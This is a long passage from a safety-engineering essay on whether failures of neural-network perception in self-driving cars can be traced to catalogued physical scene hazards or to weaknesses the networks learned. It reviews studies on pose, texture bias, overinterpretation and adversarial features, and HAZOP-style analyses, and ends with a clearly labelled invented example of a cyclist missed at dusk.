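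Suppose the engineer in the worked example trains ten more runs on a wider range of pictures. These runs detect the pedestrian in all 50 of the images that had always failed, but still fail half the time on the 100 unstable ones. Over all 20 runs, 150 images fail half the time and 850 never fail. The variance between images falls from 0.065 to 0.032, and its share of the total from 72% to 46%, although the images have not changed. The share attributed to the images therefore depends on which networks someone has tried, and ten runs that differ only in their seed will probably overstate it.

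The competition entry described in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* made 35 errors, 18 of them on a core of items that repeated runs also missed. The paper concludes that these shared errors are due to the items themselves. But all the runs started from the same model and trained only a small set of added weights, so the shared errors could equally well come from a weakness in the original model that the extra training did not remove.

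*Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) contains a clearer case. The researchers showed 16 models, including some from OpenAI, Google and xAI, objects built from 10 to 15 coloured blocks. Each object appeared in two pictures taken from opposite sides, and the models had to count the blocks of each colour. Human volunteers were right 93.3% of the time, while the best model managed 7.2%. People could read the pictures, although the models' scores alone would have suggested that this was almost impossible.

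The researchers then trained one of the models, Qwen3.5-27B, on 800 similar objects, and its accuracy on the test pictures rose from 3.0% to 68.6%. They did not change the part of the model that processes the pictures, so its output must already have contained enough information for many of the counts. They also trained a small separate program to read the counts from this output in the original model, and it got 65.0% of the objects exactly right.

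The original model's accuracy also rose, from 3.0% to 52.4%, when the researchers showed it the same blocks as flat tiles with nothing hidden. Changing either the network or the pictures therefore ended many of the failures, as the interventionist account of causation allows. The three-dimensional view can reasonably go on a hazard list, but the 16 failures don't show that the view alone was responsible. The test objects came from the same generator as the training objects, so the training may not help with photographs of real things.

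Networks can also share weaknesses because they have a common origin. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models gave the same wrong answer more often if they shared a developer or basic architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that more capable models make more similar mistakes, after allowing for chance. These studies tested language models, so they are only indirect evidence about camera perception. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) compared language models with image classifiers and found correlated errors less widespread among the classifiers.

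When several networks miss the same pedestrian, an engineer can narrow down the cause by asking people to look for her in the image. If they cannot find her either, the image probably does not contain enough information to detect her. If they can, the next step is to try networks trained on different data. If even one of them detects her, the image contains enough information, and the other networks' failure depends on what they learned. If all of them miss her, the question stays open, because nobody can try every possible network.

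Whatever their cause, shared failures limit what a car maker can gain by adding a second network. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) gives an approximate formula for the chance that two networks fail together, where each fails with probability p and ρ is the correlation between their failures:

p<sub>both</sub> ≈ ρp + p²

If each network fails once in 1,000 images and their failures are independent, both fail on the same image once in a million. With a correlation of 0.5, both fail about once in 2,000. The researchers measured correlations between 0.57 and 0.74 for networks trained on handwritten letters and small photographs. They found it hard to get the correlation below 0.5 even with separate training data and different architectures. They caution that the results do not directly apply to sensors as different as a camera and a lidar.

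## Failures that no physical description predicts

Swapping one network for another shows that the weights matter, but not whether an expert could have named the decisive image content beforehand, as a hazard catalogue requires. An expert could easily name a school bus lying on its side, but would find it much harder to name a scatter of fifty pixels that makes one trained network report a bus when another trained in the same way does not.

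### Familiar objects in unusual poses

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) tested Google's image classifier Inception-v3 on three-dimensional models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus, a fire engine and a traffic light. From ordinary viewpoints, it classified about 83% of the rendered pictures correctly, compared with 77% of real photographs from ImageNet. The team then rendered each object at random angles and positions in front of the camera. For the median object, the classifier got only 3.09% of these pictures right.

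Lighting made little difference, although it usually comes first on lists of hazards. The team rendered every object in bright, medium and dark light, and for the median object, results under the best and worst lighting differed by 2.29 percentage points.

The 97% failure rate gives every pose equal weight, although buses spend nearly all their time on their wheels, so it does not measure how often the classifier would fail on roads. Many of the objects were also far from the camera, and the classifier succeeded mostly on near ones. Alcorn and colleagues consider naming an object from an arbitrary pose an ill-posed task. The results for poses that the classifier had got right are more worrying. Starting from these poses, the team changed one setting at a time, trying 100 random values for each. The smallest change that produced a wrong answer was typically a tilt of about 8° or a sideways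 shift of 2 pixels.

An expert could have listed unusual poses without examining any network. Three angles and three distances describe a pose completely, and guidewords such as "reverse" and "other than" lead quickly to an overturned lorry. But she could not have predicted that a rotation of 8° would be enough to cause a misclassification, or how well training on unusual poses would work. Adding random poses of the 30 objects to the training images of AlexNet, an older classifier, reduced its error rate on new poses of those objects from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same categories, the error rate fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had learned to recognise particular objects from all sides, but not much about how other objects in the same categories look in unusual poses.

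Two other classifiers also failed on more than 99% of a sample of poses that Inception-v3 had confidently misclassified. All three were trained on ImageNet, and Alcorn and colleagues suggest that people tend to photograph objects from certain views. If so, what counts as unusual depends on the training set, for poses as for the vehicles and clothing in WildDash's "variations" cluster.

### Texture instead of shape

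The pictures with mixed shapes and surfaces in the experiments on error consistency go back to Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. "CNNs" are convolutional neural networks. The team used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to give a cat the skin of an elephant, for example. They made 1,280 such pictures in 16 categories, and people and networks had to choose a single category for each one. The score counts only the answers that match either the shape or the texture:

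shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People scored 95.9%. ResNet-50 scored 22.1%, and three other networks scored between 17.2% and 42.9%.

Training on ImageNet may encourage this, because most of its photographs can be classified from small patches. The team tested a network that processed only patches of 9 by 9 pixels and could not relate them to one another. Its top five guesses included the correct category for 70.0% of the photographs, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

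They then repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that surface patterns no longer indicated the category, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result. Its shape bias was 81%. It was more accurate than the ordinary ResNet-50 under almost every kind of image damage the team tried, including noise and altered contrast, but less accurate under blur. Both networks had the same architecture, so changing the learned features changed which physical hazards did the most harm.

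The hazard catalogue already covers texture, with rows for objects that have none. An expert could easily add a row for objects with the surface of something else, such as a van wrapped in a photograph of a forest. That row would have predicted many failures of the ordinary ResNet-50 but far fewer failures of the retrained one.

Later researchers have questioned whether the experiment measured texture. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the "texture" also contained colours and pieces of outline, and filled the background as well as the object. People answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have steered them towards shape. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that removing the texture from the background raised the scores of ordinary networks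 about as much as training on repainted pictures did.

The shape-bias score can also mislead. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, note that a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right has the same shape bias as one that gets 80% and 20% right. When convolutional networks could choose from all their categories, they identified the shape in an average of 4% of the mixed pictures and the texture in 21%, so about three quarters of their answers matched neither. When they could choose only from a preselected group, the figures were 20% and 30%. Their shape bias was therefore roughly 16% with all categories and 40% with the preselected group. People also had trouble with the pictures. Agreement among the study's volunteers was 0.73 for the shapes but only 0.29 for the textures, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement.

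Burgert and colleagues reduced or disrupted one kind of image information at a time and measured how much accuracy a network kept. They smoothed surfaces to reduce fine texture, using a filter that preserves edges, or cut pictures into squares and shuffled them. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after the smoothing and 83% when they shuffled a 3 by 3 grid of squares. With a 6 by 6 grid, which also breaks up small parts such as ears and wheels, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. The researchers conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape. The 80% result is weaker evidence against reliance on texture than it appears, because by their own measures a filter with nearly the same settings left about half of the texture in place.

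The choice between these accounts affects what belongs on a hazard list. If ResNet-50 relies on texture, the list should include misleading surfaces, and if it relies on small parts, hidden or broken-up parts deserve more attention. Both are physical descriptions, but researchers arrived at them by testing the trained network, and after seven years they still disagreed about which was right.

### Confident answers from meaningless fragments

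Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, found networks that could classify images without any texture or small part that an expert could name. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories such as "ship" and "dog". Their procedure masks one pixel at a time, always choosing the pixel whose loss lowers the network's confidence the least. It stops when the remaining pixels are only just enough for the network to give the same answer with at least 99% confidence. On average, the remaining pixels made up less than 5% of the picture, or about 50 of its 1,024 pixels.

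The team also reduced every picture to 5% of its pixels and trained new networks only on these fragments. The results below are for ResNet18.

| Training pictures | Test pictures | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole | Whole | 95.2% |
| Whole | 5% of pixels, chosen by the procedure | 94.8% |
| Whole | 5% of pixels, chosen at random | 10.1% |
| 5%, chosen by the procedure | 5%, chosen by the procedure | 95.0% |
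| 5%, chosen at random | 5%, chosen at random | 51.3% |

Four people who looked at 100 of the chosen fragments named the right category 19.2% of the time on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Carter and colleagues call it overinterpretation when a network finds strong evidence for a category in patterns that mean nothing to a person.

Part of this result may come from the method, which used a trained network to choose which pixels to keep. The positions of the remaining pixels may therefore encode some of that network's prediction, and a new network could learn to use that information. This doesn't explain why the original network, which was trained only on whole images, classified a few dozen pixels so confidently.

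When the team showed the fragments from one ResNet18 to another training run of the same design, accuracy fell from 94.8% to 25.8%. Both runs recognise whole pictures about equally well, but they do not rely on the same pixels. New networks trained on the fragments learned from them, even when a different architecture had selected the pixels. The patterns are therefore in the pictures, and the training run determines which ones a network uses.

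A network can classify a picture correctly from a fragment of it, but the same fragment could produce the same answer where the object is absent. Carter and colleagues found that the fragments sufficient for a network's answer were consistently smaller for pictures it misclassified than for those it got right, which suggests that some errors come from basing an answer on too little evidence.

Some fragments of the larger ImageNet photographs did have recognisable content. Inception-v3 needed an average of 9% of a photograph's pixels to be at least 90% confident, and many of those pixels lay near the border. For a pizza, they showed mostly the edge of the plate and the table, for a giant panda they included bamboo, and for a traffic light and a street sign they were in the sky. An expert could list "object without its usual background" in advance as a cause of failure. The CIFAR-10 fragments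 can only be described by listing pixel positions and colours, which change with every picture and every run.

### Patterns that predict labels but that people cannot see

Adversarial examples are a more extreme case, because the pattern added to the image is usually invisible. Someone who knows a network's weights can calculate how to make each pixel slightly lighter or darker so that the changes together push the output towards a wrong answer. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (Buckner, 2020) describes a well-known case in which a network classified a picture of a panda, altered in this way, as a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. Such changes often fool other networks too.

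Many researchers had treated this as a fault in the networks, a reaction to noise that means nothing. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that the patterns carry real information about the label. They define a feature as a function f that turns an image x into a number. Let the label y be +1 for dogs and −1 for cats. A feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average:

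E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if this remains true after the most damaging change δ from some permitted set, such as changes too small to see:

E[min<sub>δ</sub> y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Suppose, with invented numbers, that y·f(x) averages 0.9 for a feature that measures ear shape and 0.2 for one that measures a faint pattern in the fur. If a permitted change can shift either value by 0.5, the ear feature still averages 0.4 in the worst case, but the fur feature averages −0.3 and points to the wrong animal. The fur feature is useful but not robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for accuracy on unaltered pictures, so it does not discourage using the fur feature.

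To find out whether such patterns exist in real pictures, the team ran the following experiment:

1. They trained an ordinary network on a set of labelled pictures.
2. For each training picture, they picked a new category, either at random or by a fixed rule that turned, for example, every dog into a cat.
3. They altered the picture very slightly until the network gave the new category.
4. They labelled the altered picture with the new category, so that to a person the label looked wrong.
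5. They trained a new network on these pictures alone.
6. They tested the new network on ordinary pictures with correct labels.

If the tiny changes were noise, the new network should have learned nothing useful. The results below show accuracy on ordinary test pictures.

| Training pictures | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, with correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new category chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
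| Altered, new category chosen by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row has the lowest scores but is the most surprising. Under the fixed rule, pictures that look like dogs are labeled "cat". A network that learned from the visible content would call ordinary dogs cats and score below the 10% that guessing gives on CIFAR-10. The new network did better than guessing, so it must have learned mostly from the invisible changes, and what it learned also held for ordinary pictures.

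Even if the new network was only copying the first, whose answers supplied the labels, it had to learn those answers from the tiny alterations, because nothing else tied a picture to its new label. In the random version, though, traces of visible features may have contributed a little accuracy. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that another researcher has built adversarial examples from which a network can learn nothing useful, so non-robust features explain some adversarial examples but not necessarily all.

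In a separate experiment, the team rebuilt the training pictures so that they contained mainly the features that an attack-resistant network relied on. A network given ordinary training on those pictures was accurate and resisted small changes. The weakness therefore depends on the training pictures as well as the training procedure.

It is unclear whether anyone could describe these patterns. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) calls them noise-like and meaningless to humans. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes patterns that are accidents of a particular dataset from small patterns that seem meaningless alone but occur together with features people recognise. The second group may be easier to interpret than it looks, in which case an expert could describe those patterns.

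### Whether these cases can become catalogue entries

A defender of the catalogue can reply that a pose, a surface, a fragment and a faint pattern are all image content, so the experts could add four more entries. Zendel and colleagues always expected to extend their list.

An expert must be able to write a useful entry beforehand, and a tester must be able to use it to decide which images to collect. "Object in an unusual pose" meets both requirements. So does "object with a misleading surface", even if its effect varies from network to network. The fragments only partly meet them, because "object without its usual background" covers the panda and the traffic light but not the scattered pixels from CIFAR-10.

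A list of physical image causes could include an entry describing adversarial patterns as "small changes to many pixels". An expert could write that entry without a trained network, but a tester would not know from it which changes to make. In an image of 640 by 480 pixels, there are 3<sup>307,200</sup>, or about 10<sup>146,571</sup>, ways to leave each pixel as it is or make it one step lighter or darker. The entry covers all of them, but the attack uses one calculated from a network. Listing that exact pattern instead would make the entry precise, but only for networks that respond to the pattern, and the entry could be written only after someone had trained a network.

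The same problem remains when the pattern is on a physical object. Buckner describes stickers that made a network read a stop sign as a yield sign, and a printed pattern on a pair of glasses that made a face recognition system identify a 40-year-old man as the actress Milla Jovovich 87% of the time. "Stickers on signs" and "patterned glasses" describe these objects accurately, but a tester who bought ordinary patterned glasses would not have the pattern that the researchers calculated with full access to the network.

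The claim that perception failures have physical causes is easier to defend for accidental failures. Alcorn and colleagues note that the chance of encountering specially calculated pixels in the world is vanishingly small. It is therefore reasonable to list only hazards from weather, light and cameras, and leave deliberate attacks to security engineers.

That reply does not cover the patterns in ordinary pictures. The pixels in Carter and colleagues' fragments were unaltered, and Ilyas and colleagues argue that non-robust features are part of normal photographs. A network that relies on them could fail when a new camera or stronger compression removes them, even if the picture looks fine to a person. Carter and colleagues have some indirect evidence for this. When they randomly deleted a fifth of the pixels in every picture, in training and in testing, ResNet18's accuracy fell from 95.2%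 to 94.2% on ordinary pictures but rose from 75.1% to 80.4% on pictures with damage such as noise and motion blur. They suspect that the deletions disrupt patterns of this kind. In ISO 21448 terms, the damage would be the triggering condition, which an expert can list, and the network's reliance on fragile patterns would be the functional insufficiency, which the expert can't see in the scene.

### Artefacts and lens flare

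Ilyas and colleagues regard non-robust features as properties of the data that people happen not to perceive. Buckner agrees that they are more than noise, but he thinks some may be artefacts that arise from the network's processing together with statistical patterns in its input, as lens flare arises from a lens and a bright light. A flare carries information about the light's position and strength, but its appearance depends as much on the lens's diameter and filtering as on the light. A viewer who mistakes a flare in a science-fiction film for a laser beam is wrong about the scene.

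He also describes how sunlight flickering through the trees of a forest in Germany reliably gave him a visual migraine, a jagged pattern that spreads across the field of vision. Because he had no other migraines while living in Germany, the pattern perfectly predicted that he was cycling through that forest on a sunny day. But the light and his brain produced the pattern together, so it was not a feature of the forest.

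Lens flare is also a physical hazard, so a cause can belong in the catalogue even if it depends on the instrument as much as on the scene. Experts in optics can list flare because they have a theory of which lenses and light produce it. Buckner wants a comparable theory for neural networks, and he can point to one small success. Early image-generating networks often left a checkerboard pattern in their pictures. Researchers traced it to an interaction between statistical features of the input and the step size of one operation, and found ways to reduce it. A developer who knows the step size can expect the checkerboard before training begins.

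The comparison with lenses fails where a network's pattern depends on its particular training run. Two lenses of the same design produce much the same flare, so one entry covers both, but two training runs of the same ResNet18 design relied on such different image fragments that one network could barely use the other's. A theory that starts from a network's design could explain the checkerboard, but it would have to account for much more to predict those fragments.

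Buckner proposes checking whether the same feature appears under many different methods, since one that does is less likely to be an artefact of any single method. Non-robust features do fairly well on this test, because adversarial examples carry over between architectures. But networks trained on the same data can also learn the same accidental patterns from it. Buckner adds that nobody yet knows which design choices produce which features, so it is hard to know which choices to vary.

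He also warns against calling a pattern an artefact merely because people cannot see it. Many birds have an extra type of colour receptor and see contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to humans. Those contrasts are physically real, and a spectrometer could record them. The catalogue already has parameters for spectrum, so it can include properties that people can't see, but not a property that only the trained network can detect.

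Buckner points out that whether something counts as an artefact also depends on the purpose. Sky is a reasonable clue to a traffic light when sorting holiday photographs, because pictures of traffic lights often include it, but it is no help in a car, where the sky is there whether or not there is a traffic light.

### Newer and larger models

Newer networks cope better with broken-up shapes, mainly because of how developers train them. In Burgert and colleagues' test with the 6 by 6 grid, a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe kept 62% of its accuracy, compared with 28% for one with basic training. ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional design, kept 65%, still below the 76% for people. The EfficientNet and MobileNet families, though also recent, still depended heavily on local shape. Models trained on images together with text matched people most closely.

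*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports similar evidence. On small pictures with conflicting shapes and textures, standard networks still chose mostly the texture, while networks trained with language guidance relied markedly more on shape. Some criticisms of the original experiment may also apply to this test, because it too pairs the shape of one category with the texture of another.

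In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka and Abbas (2024) found that people were very good at recognising objects in unusual poses, while several recent vision networks, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 were consistently unreliable. Gemini 1.5 did very well. The pictures therefore contained enough information to identify the objects, and the other models' failures came at least partly from what they had learned or how they processed the images. When people had only a moment to look, they did no better than the networks, though they made different errors. Ollikka and Abbas suggest that recognising an unusual pose takes additional mental steps, which need time. Newer versions have since replaced these models, so the 2024 results are weak evidence of how often current ones fail.

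The experiments on fragments and non-robust features used convolutional networks from 2021 or earlier, so they do not show how strongly today's much larger models rely on such patterns. Carter and colleagues found overinterpretation even in a network that resisted adversarial attacks.

The features that networks rely on also differ by field. Burgert and colleagues found that networks for everyday photographs relied mostly on shape, while those for medical images relied more on colour and those for satellite and aerial images more on texture. A slight colour cast from a camera may therefore be a minor hazard for a system that recognises cars but a serious one for a system that examines skin.

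## Adding causes inside the learned component to the list

An engineer who knows that a network relies heavily on colour can add that weakness to her hazard list, next to the physical row for a colour cast. Several groups have tried to add such learned causes systematically by applying HAZOP to the network and its training as well as to the scene. Like the physical rows, these are useful only if they specify what a tester should collect or measure and which result would count as a failure. Rows about networks often lack this information, which rows about fog or glare usually include.

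### CV-HAZOP's rows for the algorithm

Zendel and colleagues filed row 1350 of their checklist under the algorithm. The row covers missed detections caused by incomplete models, where a "model" is the algorithm's internal description of what it is meant to detect.

A tester can use row 1350 if a programmer designed the algorithm by hand. For example, if a pedestrian detector looks for upright shapes between two and four times as tall as they are wide, the tester can see from that rule that it leaves out people who are crouching, and photograph some. In a neural network, the description of a pedestrian is spread over millions of weights, and nobody can read from them what it leaves out. Every trained network is incomplete somewhere, so row 1350 applies to all of them and gives the tester no information about the one she has to test.

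The procedure for using the checklist has the same problem. Evaluators check whether each relevant hazard is visible in their test images and create a new image if it is not. This works for fog, but no image can show that a model is incomplete. The evaluator has to guess what the model might lack, such as a cyclist towing a trailer, and that guess is really a row about objects. Zendel explains that "hazard" here mostly means a loss of quality in the sensor data, which may be why the physical rows are easier to use.

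### Applying guidewords to what the system perceives

Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities*, apply the guidewords to the output of perception instead of the physics of the scene. They examine the "world model", the car's internal account of its surroundings. The software that decides how to drive has to treat this account as true because it has nothing to check it against. If the account differs significantly from reality, the car is in what they call a hazardous internal system state.

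They reinterpreted the guidewords to describe such differences. "No" means the system fails to identify something relevant, and "as well as" means it identifies something that is not there. "Other than" covers wrong classifications, as when a Tesla mistook the moon for an amber traffic light. They also added "intermittent", for an object that the system finds, loses and finds again.

The crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg shows why this guideword is useful. The software kept changing its classification of her, and each time it discarded its record of her path, so it could not properly predict where she was going. A test on single images could have found the wrong classifications, but not the effect of switching between them.

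Analysts apply the guidewords to one driving function at a time, in a scenario they describe beforehand. Below is a shortened row for lane centring, which keeps a car in the middle of its lane.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Parameter and guideword | Lane marking recognition, "not" |
| Deviation | The system does not recognise the lane markings |
| Hazard | The car cannot orient itself in its lane |
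| Consequence on an A-road | The car may cross into oncoming traffic |
| Causes | Faulty camera; incorrect interpretation of camera data; camera data out of range; environmental factors that hide the markings |

The row lists the camera, the software and the scene as possible causes of the same deviation, whereas CV-HAZOP's rule assigns each hazard to the place where it first occurs. A tester can also check the deviation itself by driving on various roads and counting the markings that the system misses. But "incorrect interpretation of camera data" is listed as a cause in all 26 rows of the lane-centring analysis, and it does not indicate which markings the network will misread, or why.

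Environmental factors appear as a cause in only 14 of the 26 rows. They are missing from the row for "more", in which the system recognises more lane markings than there are. Yet Molloy and McDermid illustrate "more" with an aircraft taxiing system that mistook joins in the concrete for painted lines. A full account of that error needs to include both the joins and the software's failure to distinguish them from paint.

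The York analysis is deliberately not tied to a particular camera or algorithm, so that engineers can reuse it for many cars. Molloy and McDermid expect the resulting safety requirements to cover matters such as the network's architecture and training images, but they leave these requirements out of their example tables. Because networks can be subject to geometric illusions such as the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines appear to differ in length, they recommend adding training images from places with fewer straight lines and right angles. A tester could test this recommendation by comparing errors in judging distance on city streets and winding country lanes, then repeating the comparison after retraining on such images.

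### Applying guidewords inside the network

Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022) look further into the learned component in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. Their method, HILLS, applies guidewords at three levels: the whole system, the life cycle of the network (including data collection, labelling and training) and the inside of the network. They tried it on an underwater robot that uses a YOLO detector to find its dock. The table gives one row from each level, with the wording shortened.

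| Level | Step | Deviation | Result | Cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System | Sending data from the camera to the classifier | No action | Erratic path | The sensor briefly sends no data | Acoustic guidance as a second source |
| Life cycle | Labelling | Wrong label | Low accuracy | People make mistakes | Check the labels |
| Inside the network | Extracting features | Imprecise extraction | Wrong outputs | Too few layers | More layers |

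The life-cycle rows fill a gap in CV-HAZOP, which covers the chain from light source to output but not the history of the training images. Qi and colleagues redefine the guideword "less" to mean too little data and add others, such as "wrong", "incomplete" and "perturbed" (changed by an attacker). Testers can check many of these rows directly. For example, they can look for wrong labels by having a second person relabel 1,000 of the training images and counting the disagreements.

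The rows about the inside of the network are harder to test. Qi and colleagues include this level because, even after a thorough analysis of the development process, the convolutional layers may "fail to extract features accurately". In a chemical plant, the design specifies the flow through a pipe, perhaps 10 litres a minute, so an engineer can measure the flow and recognise a deviation such as "less". Training a network sets a target for the final output and adjusts the layers in between to meet it, so those layers have no intended values of their own to deviate from.

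An engineer can supply a reference by training a small separate program to read a fact from a layer's output, as in the experiment with coloured blocks. Suppose that in 95% of dusk images this program can tell from the twelfth layer's output whether a cyclist is present, while the whole detector finds her in only 60%. The information has then reached the twelfth layer, but the later layers fail to use it. If the small program also fails, the information may be missing, or the program may be too simple to find it.

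Other rows concern settings that engineers choose before training, and these are easier to test. In one, a badly chosen pooling layer loses information. Pooling shrinks the grid of values inside a network, often by keeping only the largest value in each 2 by 2 block. After five such steps, one position covers 32 by 32 pixels of the original image, so two bicycle lamps 10 pixels apart can fall in the same position. A tester can work this out from the design and then try lamps at different distances, without knowing the network's weights.

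Another row covers units that stop responding. Many networks use units that output their weighted sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If each training step changes the weights too much, a unit's sum can become negative for every image. The unit then always outputs zero, and ordinary training can no longer correct it. A tester can run 10,000 images through the network and count the units that never respond. But a network may have many such units and still detect cyclists well, so the count cannot establish that they caused a particular miss.

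Adding layers, the suggested remedy for imprecise extraction, is also a weak guide to the cause of a failure. Deeper networks are often more accurate, but Meding and colleagues found that changing the architecture hardly altered which photographs their networks got wrong.

Qi and colleagues connect the three levels by looking for rows that share a guideword. For example, "no action" at the system level and "no localisation" in the life cycle both contain "no", so analysts should consider whether one leads to the other. They acknowledge that this works only in the ideal case that analysts choose identical words. They also sketch a Bayesian network, a diagram that gives a probability to each link between causes and effects, but their probabilities are only illustrative. A tester who finds wrong labels therefore still cannot tell how often they will send the robot off course.

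Analysts using HILLS can stop before the lower levels if they have dealt with all hazards at the higher ones, where Qi and colleagues assume remedies are easier to apply. This is sensible for protecting the robot, because acoustic guidance helps whatever caused the camera to fail, but it can leave a network's errors unexplained.

An overlapping team took a more quantitative approach. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, estimate the probability that a classifier is wrong on a random input from its actual use. They use HAZOP and fault trees to derive how low this probability needs to be. In a simplified example with invented numbers, cyclists at dusk make up 2% of the inputs, and the classifier fails on 30% of them and on 1% of all other inputs:

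0.02 × 0.30 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0158

Cyclists at dusk account for 0.006 of this total, or 38% of the failures. How often they appear depends on the roads, while the classifier's 30% failure rate on them also depends on its weights. Dong and colleagues' full method also tests small changes to each input. It produces a requirement that a tester can check without understanding any of the classifier's layers, but it does not explain why the classifier fails.

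### Nine safety concerns and the three that a catalogue helps with

*Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*, by four engineers at Bosch, lists nine concerns about using deep learning for perception. Some lead directly to weaknesses in a system, while others make the system hard to assess. The paper matches each concern with possible remedies, including targeted testing based on a catalogue, for which it cites CV-HAZOP.

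| Concern | Problem | Remedies include |
|---|---|---|
| SC-1 | The data do not represent the real world well | Catalogue-based testing |
| SC-2 | The world changes after training, for example when new vehicles appear | Regular updates |
| SC-3 | Nobody can explain how the network reaches its outputs | Tools that highlight the decisive parts of an image |
| SC-4 | Nobody knows how the network behaves in rare critical situations | Catalogue-based testing |
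| SC-5 | The network's stated confidence is unreliable | Better confidence estimates |
| SC-6 | Small changes, weather or attacks can upset the network | Catalogue-based testing |
| SC-7 | The test images are too similar to the training images | Rules for separating them |
| SC-8 | The labels are poor | Labelling guidelines |
| SC-9 | The scores ignore safety | Scores that count the objects that matter |

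The paper lists catalogue-based testing as helping against SC-1, SC-4 and SC-6, but it helps only partly in each case. For SC-4, the Bosch engineers warn that it is hardly possible to identify beforehand which rare situations will be critical for a network, because the network responds to the data and not to what the scene means to a person. A catalogue can supply situations that people recognise as rare and dangerous, such as an overturned lorry. To find the others, the paper recommends random field tests, in which engineers discover problems by chance.

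For SC-6, a catalogue covers blur, smudges on the windscreen and poor exposure, but deliberate attacks need a separate analysis of what an attacker could do. For SC-1, the catalogue helps find gaps in the data. However, if engineers add so many difficult scenes to a test set that, for example, half of the images show fog, the failure rate no longer estimates how often the system will fail on ordinary roads. They therefore need one test set that reflects normal driving and another that concentrates on hazards.

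The other six concerns matter for tracing failures too. Poor labels (SC-8) can teach a network the wrong thing and make its test results misleading. Overlap between test and training images (SC-7) can hide a weakness, for example if neighbouring frames of the same video appear in both sets. The scores in SC-9 can overstate a problem, because a pedestrian missed 500 metres away counts as much as one missed directly in front of the car. An engineer looking only at the image that caused a failure would not find any of these problems.

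### Pairing a scene condition with a learned weakness

The Bosch paper uses the framework of ISO 21448, in which an error requires both a functional insufficiency and a trigger. For example, a network's weakness at detecting cyclists at dusk leads to missed cyclists only if the car drives at dusk. A network without that weakness can still detect them then, as long as the image contains enough information. A carmaker can therefore prevent the failure by keeping the car off the road at dusk or by improving the network.

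The paper uses the preliminary 2019 edition of ISO 21448, which calls the exposing condition a "triggering event"; the full 2022 standard calls it a "triggering condition". ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles, builds on ISO 21448 for learned components. It covers errors that arise because a component's outputs are not good enough, even though nothing has broken. It also gives datasets their own life cycle, with requirements and checks, so an engineer can record a shortage of dusk images as a defect in the data.

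Pairs of this kind can fail to explain anything. Saying that a network missed a cyclist at dusk because it is weak at detecting cyclists at dusk only restates the failure. A useful description of a weakness should predict something beyond the failure that suggested it. For example, if the weakness is that the training images show too few cyclists at dusk, adding more images of cyclists at dusk should help, and adding the same number of daylight images should help much less.

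### A cyclist missed at dusk

Suppose version 4.2 of a car's detector misses a cyclist 40 metres ahead at dusk. She is riding away from the car without a rear lamp. The following investigation and its numbers are invented.

The engineer shows the image to three colleagues, and all of them find the cyclist, so the image contains enough information to detect the cyclist. She then builds 200 similar scenes in a simulator and renders each one in daylight and at dusk, changing only the light. The detector finds the cyclist in 190 of the daylight scenes and 120 of the dusk scenes, so low light makes it miss more cyclists in these scenes.

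To look for a learned weakness, she checks the training set and finds that only 90 of its 12,000 cyclist images show dusk. She makes two larger sets by adding 1,500 daylight images of cyclists to one copy of the original and 1,500 dusk images of cyclists to another. Because results vary between training runs, she trains five networks on each of the three sets and tests them all on the simulated scenes.

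| Training images | Detected in daylight | Detected at dusk |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 60% |
| Original plus 1,500 in daylight | 95% | 62% |
| Original plus 1,500 at dusk | 95% | 88% |

With the original training set, detection falls from 95% in daylight to 60% at dusk, a loss of 35 percentage points. Adding dusk images to the training set cuts the loss to 7 points (95% to 88%), so the other 28 points depended on the training images. The extra images made no difference in daylight, so the weakness mattered only at dusk. The remaining 7-point loss may come from information missing from images taken at dusk or from a weakness that more training could remove.

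These averages do not establish what happened in the original image, so she also runs the networks on that image. One of the five networks trained on the original set finds the cyclist, while all five trained with extra dusk images do. She can now write a two-part entry.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scene condition | Cyclist without a rear lamp, seen from behind at dusk (CV-HAZOP: light source, intensity, "less") |
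| Evidence for the condition | Reducing the light in 200 simulated scenes cut detection from 95% to 60% |
| Learned weakness | Too little learned about cyclists in low light |
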